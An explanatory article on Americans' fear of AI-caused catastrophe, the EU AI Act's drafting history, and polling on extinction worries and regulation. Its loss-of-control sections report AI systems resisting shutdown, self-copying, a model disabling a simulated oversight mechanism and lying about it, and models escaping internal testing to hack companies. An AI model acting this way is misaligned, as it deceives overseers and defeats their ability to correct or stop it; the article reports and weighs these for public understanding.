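# Fear of AI catastrophe among Americans and policymakers, and whether laws such as the EU AI Act address it

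## What do people fear from AI, and what were laws like the AI Act written for?

Fear of AI catastrophe is the worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people on a very large scale or end humanity. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised versions of it decades ago. For most of the time since, it stayed among researchers, but it has now reached ordinary politics. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and some lawmakers, security officials and heads of AI companies agree. Meanwhile, governments have written their first general laws on AI. The best known, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, also binds American companies that offer their models in Europe. Its drafters began with other worries, mostly about unfair or unsafe uses of software, and added rules for the most capable AI models partway through drafting.

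People often use "existential risk" and "catastrophic risk" interchangeably. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives.

### Three kinds of concern

Someone who is "worried about AI" may have in mind any of three quite different things.

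One fear is of present harms, which AI already causes or could cause with today's uses: discrimination, surveillance, fraud and lost jobs. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives a typical case. An employer or a public benefits agency uses software to decide on applications. The software turns somebody down and nobody can find out why, so nobody can tell whether that person was treated unfairly.

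Another fear is catastrophic misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do enormous damage. The standard example is someone with little training in biology using a chatbot's guidance to make a dangerous pathogen. In 2025 several AI developers put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. A novice would still have to get the materials and do the lab work, and it is hard to measure how much of an obstacle that would be. Hackers already use AI in computer attacks. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, reported in its newsletter that hacker groups from Iran and China were using AI to launch far more attacks, some of them on critical infrastructure in the United States and Britain. A catastrophic attack would be a group using a stronger model to shut down a power grid for weeks.

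The last is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This could happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a company might set a very capable system to work on AI research, and the system might copy itself onto outside computers to keep working, gather money and access, and resist its operators' attempts to stop it. Nobody has seen this happen. The nearest thing so far came in July 2026, when models escaped internal testing and hacked into real companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

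A law that addresses one of these fears may do nothing about another. Auditing hiring software for bias, for example, has no effect on whether a chatbot explains how to culture a virus.

### The argument for loss of control

The case for taking loss of control seriously runs in three steps.

Companies are building AI that works toward goals, meaning that it picks one action after another to bring about a result. Some of them are aiming at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could outmaneuver the people in charge of it. Skeptics reply that to escape human control, an AI would have to hide its behavior from monitors, get hold of computers and money, and survive people's efforts to shut it down, all in the real world and over a long period. Some researchers think AI will never have all these abilities together. There is less reason to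 doubt it than there was, since the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but that trend doesn't settle whether AI will gain the full combination.

The next concern is that training is imperfect. Developers reward behavior that scores well rather than writing a model's goals into its code, so a model can learn something that scored well in training but differs from what they wanted. Researchers once trained a game-playing program to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, says developers still have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). But the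 coin program wasn't plotting anything, and the argument depends on training errors that persist and grow into aims that conflict with people's. The evidence so far doesn't show whether they would. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic also point out that their more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions more often, although Nolan adds that the remaining lapses can do more damage.

The next step in the argument is that developers may fail to correct a bad goal. If they noticed it in time, they could retrain the model or switch it off. But staying on helps a system achieve almost any goal, so it could come to resist shutdown without anyone having trained it to. Bad goals are also hard to notice because models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. In one laboratory study, researchers told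 a model to reach its goal "at all costs." It disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, produced false statements about what it had done. One can fairly object that the instruction strongly encouraged this behavior. People also decide what an AI system can access, and a system without internet access or permission to run code has few ways to escape human control. Those who find the scenario implausible often argue that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior early.

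Because the argument needs every step, small differences in how likely each step seems can produce large differences in the result. Someone who gives each step even odds, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one chance in eight of losing control. Someone who gives each step one chance in five gets less than one in a hundred. Neither has data to settle the odds of each step, so both results are rough estimates. They are also estimates of losing control. Extinction would further require that a system beyond human control kill everyone, rather than push people aside or do terrible but limited damage.

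### A law about uses

European lawmakers started with very different concerns. On April 21, 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a draft law aimed, in its own words, at the "risks of specific uses of AI". Under this approach, known as risk-based regulation, legal duties grow with the risk of a use. A company that uses AI to recommend songs has few or no duties. If it uses much the same technique to screen job applicants, it has serious obligations, and a few uses, such as social scoring, are banned for everyone. The Act's term "high-risk system" refers to AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit or policing, and does not mean that the system could cause a catastrophe.

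The draft AI Act had the usual aims of European product law. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal lists safe products that respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement of existing law and a single market for trustworthy AI. Preventing human extinction is not among these aims, and few people in 2021 would have expected it to be.

Sorting AI systems by use lets regulators concentrate on harmful uses and leave the rest alone. It works less well when nobody can name the use in advance. The model behind a chatbot can draft letters, write code and answer chemistry questions, and its provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) cannot know which of these a customer will want. Sorting by use is even less suited to loss of control, because that danger, if it is real, comes from what a system can do and could arise at the developer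 before the system has any customers.

General-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products, were therefore missing from the Commission's draft. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the Parliament proposed adding them, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). ChatGPT largely prompted this change, but the Council had started before OpenAI released it in November 2022. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of that year, had already proposed rules for a "general purpose AI system", which it defined by functions such as image recognition, question answering and translation (*The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). ChatGPT's rapid spread then "caught European policymakers off-guard", according to *Comparative Global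 AI Regulation* (2024). A separate set of duties followed for "foundation models", the Parliament's name for the large models on which other companies build.

The Council settled its position on the Act in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on December 9, 2023, and *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) records that the Parliament passed the Act on March 13, 2024. The final law still regulates uses of AI, and newer provisions put duties on the providers of general-purpose models. The duties are heavier for the most capable models, and the law uses the computing power spent on training as a rough sign of capability. These heavier duties concern "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to such models.

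### How extinction entered public debate

While the AI Act was being negotiated, public debate shifted toward the risk of catastrophe. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about its risks. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement committed its signatories to so little that even people building the technology could sign it. Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but leaders from Meta did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

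Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come more from the people who control a technology than from the technology itself. On that view, a warning signed by the heads of the leading laboratories draws attention away from the laboratories.

Ursula von der Leyen cited the statement within months, in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. She was president of the European Commission, which had drafted the AI Act, and the Act was still under negotiation. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that she also called for a global panel on AI modeled on the United Nations' climate panel. Her speech does not show that anyone wrote the Act's rules for general-purpose models with extinction in mind.

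A second statement, of October 22, 2025, went much further. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gathered signatures for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. The institute also listed seven former members of Congress from both parties and AI researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Not all the signatories saw it as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists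 Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Either way, they were asking for a law to stop companies from building the superintelligence they were openly trying to build.

On September 8, 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A week later, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) observed that AI company chief executives had sustained the attention by calling for a slowdown.

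Other researchers had quit with similar warnings, but this time colleagues still at the company publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), answered that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and said that, in his own judgment, the chance was above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both remarks appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

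The episode matters less than its audience figures suggest. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes part of the difference between Leike's audience and Coxon's to timing, because a public already angry about data centers was ready to listen to Coxon. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they meet it, whether or not it is true. This can happen with sound warnings as easily as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

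Fortune (2026) reported that the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and said that alarm without specific evidence of negligence would lead to "terrible policy". Her criticism seems partly fair, because readers could not check what he described and his post proposed no legislation. An older charge is that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations. That does not fit Coxon well, since he told reporters that he left before any of his shares in the company vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

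Even people who take the risk seriously disagreed about how close it is. Axios wrote that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. A day later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term."

Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, Common Dreams reported. The EU AI Act, which began with hiring software and product safety, already covered the most capable models. Does the law do anything about the catastrophe that Hubinger and many Americans fear, and do its American counterparts do any better?

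## How many Americans fear that AI could end humanity?

A little under half of Americans are concerned that AI could end humanity, according to the longest-running measure. YouGov, a company that polls a panel of volunteers online, has asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. That share had fallen to 36% in a survey from late November and early December 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025), and 45% at the start of April 2026, according to YouGov (2026).

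By spring 2026, concern had roughly returned to where it started. The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so a difference between two of them could easily be due to chance unless it is at least five or six points. The drop after 2023 was well above that threshold, and the rise in spring 2025 was just above it. The two-point change between June 2025 and April 2026 could easily be noise.

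The order of the questions doesn't explain the 46% in YouGov's first poll. That poll came soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, and YouGov mentioned the letter's "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. After some criticism of this, YouGov ran a second poll that April, of 1,000 adult citizens. Respondents first considered whether humanity might end from any cause, and YouGov asked about a pause only after the extinction questions. Respondents could also answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and 10% did. In this poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. The letter itself might still explain the figure, because both polls closely followed the publicity around it.

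### Who is worried

Liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless concern among moderates fell substantially, overall concern also rose.

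The partisan split seems to be recent. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick the most likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned that AI would end the human race. The sample included only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the four-point gap between them could be due to chance.

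However, many Democrats don't call themselves liberal, so a gap between liberals and conservatives is usually wider than a gap between the parties. Some of the apparent jump between April and September probably comes from the difference between ideology and party.

In a Politico poll from mid-September 2026, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" included equal shares of Harris and Trump voters (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

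The parties differ more about AI in general. In a September 18–21 poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). "Risks" covers much more than extinction, though, and Democrats worry more than Republicans about several everyday effects of technology. Earlier in 2026, YouGov found that 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effects on the environment, while 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans were concerned about discrimination.

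Liberals may have grown more worried in reaction to President Trump, who has pushed AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, as The Express Tribune notes. Voters often take cues from politicians they like and react against those they don't. That should also have made conservatives less worried, but conservatives didn't become less worried. Perhaps Trump's reassurances only kept their worry from rising like everyone else's, or perhaps the explanation is wrong; we can't tell which from the polls.

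The age gap changed at least as much but drew less attention. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Three years later, concern had fallen to 43% in the younger group and risen to 44% in the older one. The 2026 sample had only 283 people under 30 and 209 people 65 or over, so the exact sizes of these shifts are uncertain, but both look too large to be due to chance.

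Polls give little support to the idea that people fear AI because they don't know much about it. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, when overall concern was at its lowest, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, MarketingProfs reported. However, age could explain both the knowledge and the fear. In August 2025, 34% of adults under 30 told YouGov that they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those 65 and over.

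People who have worked in the technology industry seem about as concerned about human extinction as Americans overall, though the evidence is rough. When YouGov asked in February 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 43% of them were concerned, compared with 41% of all respondents. Education makes little difference either. In April 2026, 43% of college graduates and 46% of other adults were concerned about AI ending humanity. However, 21% of graduates were not concerned at all, compared with 13% of those without a degree, and far fewer graduates were unsure.

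### Why other polls give such different answers

Other pollsters have reported figures from 27% to 73%. The lower figure is the share of registered voters who said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The higher figure is the share of adults who were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Politico result falls between these, as does that of a Yahoo/YouGov poll reported in Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a related fear, that AI models will harm people on their own initiative.

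| Poll | Dates and sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | October 23–27, 2025; 1,770 adults | Whether AI will destroy humanity one day | Most call it likely |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026; 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% call it likely |
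| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | September 13–15, 2026; 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Results of September 18, 2026; Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Results of September 30, 2026; adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |

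Public opinion surely didn't swing back and forth this much within a year. Most of the spread comes from the questions.

The two polls that measured concern about extinction or survival used different wording. YouGov found that 45% were concerned that AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that it *could potentially* threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% might worry about what AI could do without worrying that it will kill everyone. "Threaten" is also weaker than "end", since people can survive a threat to their survival.

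The two polls also differ in how many people gave no opinion. In YouGov's poll, 18% answered "not sure", while Quinnipiac's published answers leave only about 2% unaccounted for. Excluding these people raises YouGov's 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's 73% to 74%, which removes about a quarter of the gap. The softer wording and the roughly six months between the polls must account for the rest.

Concern is also a different thing from a forecast. A parent may be very concerned about a disease that the child almost certainly doesn't have. Conversely, someone may think extinction likely and shrug, because it seems far off or there is nothing to be done. In principle this could explain why The Argument's 27%, who call extinction likely, are so many fewer than YouGov's 45%, who are concerned about it. But YouGov's second poll of April 2023 covered both, and for AI the two figures nearly matched: 46%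 were concerned and 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. (They came apart for an "act of God", which 62% thought likely and only 42% were concerned about.)

The Yahoo/YouGov result makes the low figure in The Argument's poll even harder to explain. Both polls were about likelihood, yet in October 2025 most respondents thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and seven months later only 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Concern wasn't falling in that period, so a change of opinion is a poor explanation. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, but hardly by that much. The best guess is that "destroy humanity" is a looser phrase than "go extinct". It could also cover the collapse of civilization, or a future in which machines run everything and people no longer matter, whereas extinction means that everyone is dead.

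The Politico poll asked people how large they thought the risk was. News reports said that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk; the three published answers add up to 63%. That total depends heavily on the 26% who chose "moderate", the mildest of the three, since only 37% chose a greater risk. The poll doesn't show what probability people meant by "moderate", which might be one in three for one person and one in fifty for another. According to Landymore, 22% saw a very small risk or none.

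Poll answers about the end of humanity depend heavily on the time frame. A poll about what will happen "eventually" or "one day" groups people who expect disaster within five years with people who expect it in five centuries. When YouGov asked in 2023 about the end of humanity from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium. The ten-year figure was 30% among adults under 30 and 13% among those 65 and over, and the gap narrowed over longer periods. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, but a poll without a deadline can't show how many Americans agree with him.

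### Named threats and easy agreement

People express more concern about extinction when a pollster names a cause, because a vivid cause brings the danger to mind. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the human race coming to an end. Later in the same questionnaire, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a general one that includes it.

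Mentioning AI in the question seems to raise reported concern only slightly. In 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing extinction, compared with 43% about extinction in general. In April 2026, 45% were concerned about AI, compared with 41% about "a technology" a month earlier. Each difference could be due to chance. But concern about one cause logically shouldn't exceed concern about a broader category that includes it, so mentioning AI may have added a few points.

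The share of people who name AI falls much further when they have to choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov let respondents select up to three things from a list as "most likely to cause human extinction", and only 16% selected "robots / artificial intelligence". The table compares this with the 2023 poll, in which people rated each threat separately.

| Threat | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Selected among up to three, August 2025 |
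|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| A pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| An asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

In the last row, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about aliens ending the human race, but only 2% put aliens among the likeliest causes when they had to choose. Evidently many people will say they are "somewhat concerned" about nearly any threat a pollster names. One in ten was concerned about all nine threats in the 2023 poll. When people had to choose, the figure for AI fell proportionally less than the figure for aliens but much more than the figure for nuclear war, and AI dropped behind asteroids.

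The three-choice limit probably isn't the main reason that only 16% chose AI. The percentages for all the options, including "other", add up to 208%. Since 10% of respondents answered "don't know", the rest selected about 2.3 options each on average, so many people had a choice left over and didn't use it on AI. The limit may matter more for comparing the parties, because 56% of Democrats chose climate change, against 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats less room for AI. A better objection is that the two polls are more than two years apart and that "most likely" isn't the same as "concerned". But the passage of time can't explain the drop to 16%, because concern about AI was 43% in June 2025, two months before the three-choice poll.

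Survey researchers also worry about agreement bias, the habit of agreeing with whatever statement is presented. The Yahoo/YouGov poll seems to show this bias. Most respondents called it likely that AI would destroy humanity, but 61% also called it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central. At least 11% must therefore have called both likely.

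Someone could hold both views without contradiction, since people might, for example, use AI no smarter than themselves to start a war. But the 61% doesn't fit with other polls. When YouGov asked the question the other way around in April 2026, 10% said AI was already more intelligent than people, 44% said it was likely to become so, and only 27% thought it unlikely. Most Americans therefore say either that AI will probably surpass people or that it probably won't, depending on how the question is phrased.

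Part of this may be honest uncertainty. Someone who thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening can fairly call both it and its opposite "somewhat likely".

 

Whatever mix of habit and uncertainty leads people to answer "likely" in these polls, the answer is much weaker than a forecast. The claim that most Americans *expect* AI to destroy humanity rests mainly on the Yahoo/YouGov poll, which is weak evidence for it.

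### Polling after alarming news

Another problem with the September 2026 polls is that respondents may have been reporting what they had just heard. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, and Public First began interviewing for Politico on September 13. In those few days, Landymore recounts, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also came out for slowing AI development. Quinnipiac University Poll opened its release by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

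Concern fell from 46% soon after the open letter of 2023 to 36% some twenty months later, which suggests that such fear can fade. If concern follows the same pattern after the 2026 warnings, the September figures are a peak, and polls in 2027 or 2028 will be lower. But the comparison is limited, because concern had already climbed back to 45% by April 2026, months before Coxon resigned, so the September news can't have caused that part of the rise.

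Measuring the effect of the news requires asking the same question before and after it, and YouGov's series comes closest to doing that. Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned in its April poll, while liberals were far more concerned than conservatives in its September figures. Liberals may have reacted to the news, but the gap could equally come from a drift in opinion over the summer or from comparing parties in April and ideologies in September.

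Quinnipiac also repeated a question, asking in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% of Americans expected more harm, little changed from March. So the warnings did not make people more negative about AI in general. They may have raised only the fear of extinction, which would make sense, since nothing Coxon wrote bears on whether a chatbot is useful at work. Or they may have changed opinion less than the headlines suggested.

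### People using AI, or AI acting alone

People who fear that AI could end humanity may be worried about misuse rather than loss of control. Asked to choose in a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

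A forced choice like this shows which fear is greater, but little about how strong either one is. Many of the 52% may also be worried about autonomous AI. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, so it seems unlikely that only a third take the possibility seriously. But "harm" could mean anything from a bad medical recommendation to a massacre, so the CBS result can't be grouped with the polls on extinction.

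In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 57% of respondents were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, more than three times the 18% who were very concerned about the end of the human race. Another 23% were somewhat concerned about oversight. Some of these people surely fear losing control of AI, but concern about oversight doesn't necessarily mean that. A woman whose insurer let software reject her claim would give the same answer, though her complaint is about a company that chose to take people out of the process, not about a system that nobody can shut down.

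In the same poll, 44% were very concerned about AI leading to the creation of harmful weapons and 28% were somewhat concerned. Here too, fear of what people might do with AI was much more common than fear that AI will end humanity. Asked whom they trusted more to decide on the use of deadly force, 53% chose military leaders and 3% chose the military's AI systems, while 16% trusted both equally and the rest weren't sure.

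What Americans fear about AI matters more for judging laws than exactly how many are afraid. A rule against misuse would address the more common of the two fears in Quinnipiac's poll, but not the concern of the one-third of Americans who worry more about AI agents acting by themselves.

### What the numbers support

A plausible estimate is that about one in six Americans hold this fear strongly. In April 2026, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. In September, 17% thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, and a year earlier 16% had placed AI among the most likely causes of extinction. These figures agree partly by chance, since they come from different questions, and nobody knows how much the groups overlap. Quinnipiac found more than twice as many people, 38%, "very concerned", but its question was milder and came after a month of warnings.

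A much larger group is concerned, but less firmly. Close to half of Americans express at least some concern when pollsters ask plainly whether AI will end the human race, and even at the low point in late 2024 more than a third did. Many of them would probably answer differently if the question were worded differently or listed different threats alongside AI. Their concern is still real. People have vague views on most subjects they seldom have to think about, and a poll may be the first time they have put this one into words.

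Most Americans say AI poses a serious possible danger when that is all they are asked, with 63% saying so in the Politico poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's. Both polls came right after the September warnings, so it is uncertain how large the majority would be in a quieter month. There is much less evidence that most Americans expect extinction. The Argument's 27% figure counts against it, as does the small share who picked AI when nuclear war and pandemics were also options.

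## What do voters want done, and how much do they care?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more strictly and companies to develop it more slowly, but very few rank AI among their most important issues. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. Earlier that year, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, according to The Argument.

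### Stricter rules

Polls with differently worded questions have found that most Americans want more AI regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in the summer of 2026, 68% of adults, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. In a Quinnipiac University Poll in March, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support may have been lower in that poll because the question gave people a reason to oppose strict regulation.

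In a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

These answers make Quinnipiac's 86% less impressive. The question mentioned a drawback, slower development, but only people who like the current speed would see it as one. "Independent safety standards" are also easy to favor, as are the "guardrails" that 91% called important in the same poll. A tougher question would have people choose between safety and something else they value.

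In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to manage AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The wording leans toward caution, since hardly anyone likes to oppose being careful. The AP-NORC poll did not have this tilt on the question of China. Slightly fewer than half of its respondents called competing with China highly important, while about 8 in 10 said the same about keeping AI under human control. President Trump's main argument against slowing down, that China would gain an advantage, seems to persuade only a minority, though Republicans give it more weight than Democrats do.

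Voters are less sure about working with other countries. In May 2026 they split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and 6 in 10 Republicans preferred to act independently, according to Fox News (2026). But two months later, the Program for Public Consultation (2026), a research group at the University of Maryland, found that 79% of Americans, including 81% of Republicans, favored working toward a treaty against AI weapons that can fire without a direct human command. People seem more willing to accept international rules when pollsters name a specific danger than when they ask about coordination in general.

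### A slowdown, a pause or a ban

Americans agree much less about stopping AI development altogether. Support for some kind of halt ranges from 30% to 68%, and the two highest figures come from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that organized the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the result. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults.

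| Poll | Sponsor or pollster | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | A university | Four options for the pace of AI development | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| CBS News, September 2026 | A broadcaster | Whether to slow or stop AI development | Americans want to slow it but not stop it |
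| Politico/Public First, September 13–15, 2026 | A news outlet | A pause | 48% for, 31% against |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, early September 2026 | A progressive polling firm | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Bryson Gillette, September 29–October 5, 2025 | An advocacy group | An immediate pause | Just under two-thirds for |

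Much of the spread comes from the choices each poll offered. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead of stopping, and nearly half did. If they had to vote for or against a pause, and two in five of them voted for it, support would rise from 30% to about 49%, almost exactly Politico's figure. Four in five would have to vote for it to reach the 68% in the Data for Progress poll.

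Data for Progress found more support for a halt than Politico did, but the September warnings don't explain the difference. Data for Progress published its result the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it must have done nearly all its interviews before the news broke, whereas Politico polled afterward.

Undecided people account for part of the difference between the two polls. About 21% of Politico's respondents took neither side, compared with 7% of Data for Progress's. Among those who did, support was 61% in the Politico poll and 73% in the Data for Progress poll, which narrows the gap in support from 20 points to 12.

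The rest may come from how the proposal was described. Common Dreams describes the banned systems as ones that could surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down. If respondents read something similar, they probably saw little reason to object. The proposal also combines a pause with a ban, so a voter who liked only one might have supported the whole package. Still, 63% of Republicans supported a plan from two of the most progressive members of Congress, which is hard to explain by wording alone.

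In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of respondents want AI development to slow down or stop, counting the two strictest answers together. Whether a majority wants it to stop, even temporarily, depends on how the pollster presents the choice.

### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how important an issue is to voters compared with other issues. A large majority can take the same side on an issue that has almost no salience. Most people have an opinion on daylight saving time, for instance, but hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of it.

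AI was a very low priority for voters in the poll that The Argument ran around the start of June 2026. In that poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but most of them, 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, which is roughly one in thirteen of those who thought it likely.

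The same figures suggest that most people who prioritize AI do so for reasons other than fear of extinction. Only about a third of the 6% who put AI in their top two thought extinction likely, not much more than the 27% among all voters, though rounding makes the comparison rough.

Between two and three times as many people expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs as predicted extinction in The Argument's poll. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected job losses over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expected them within ten years, up from 73% a year before.

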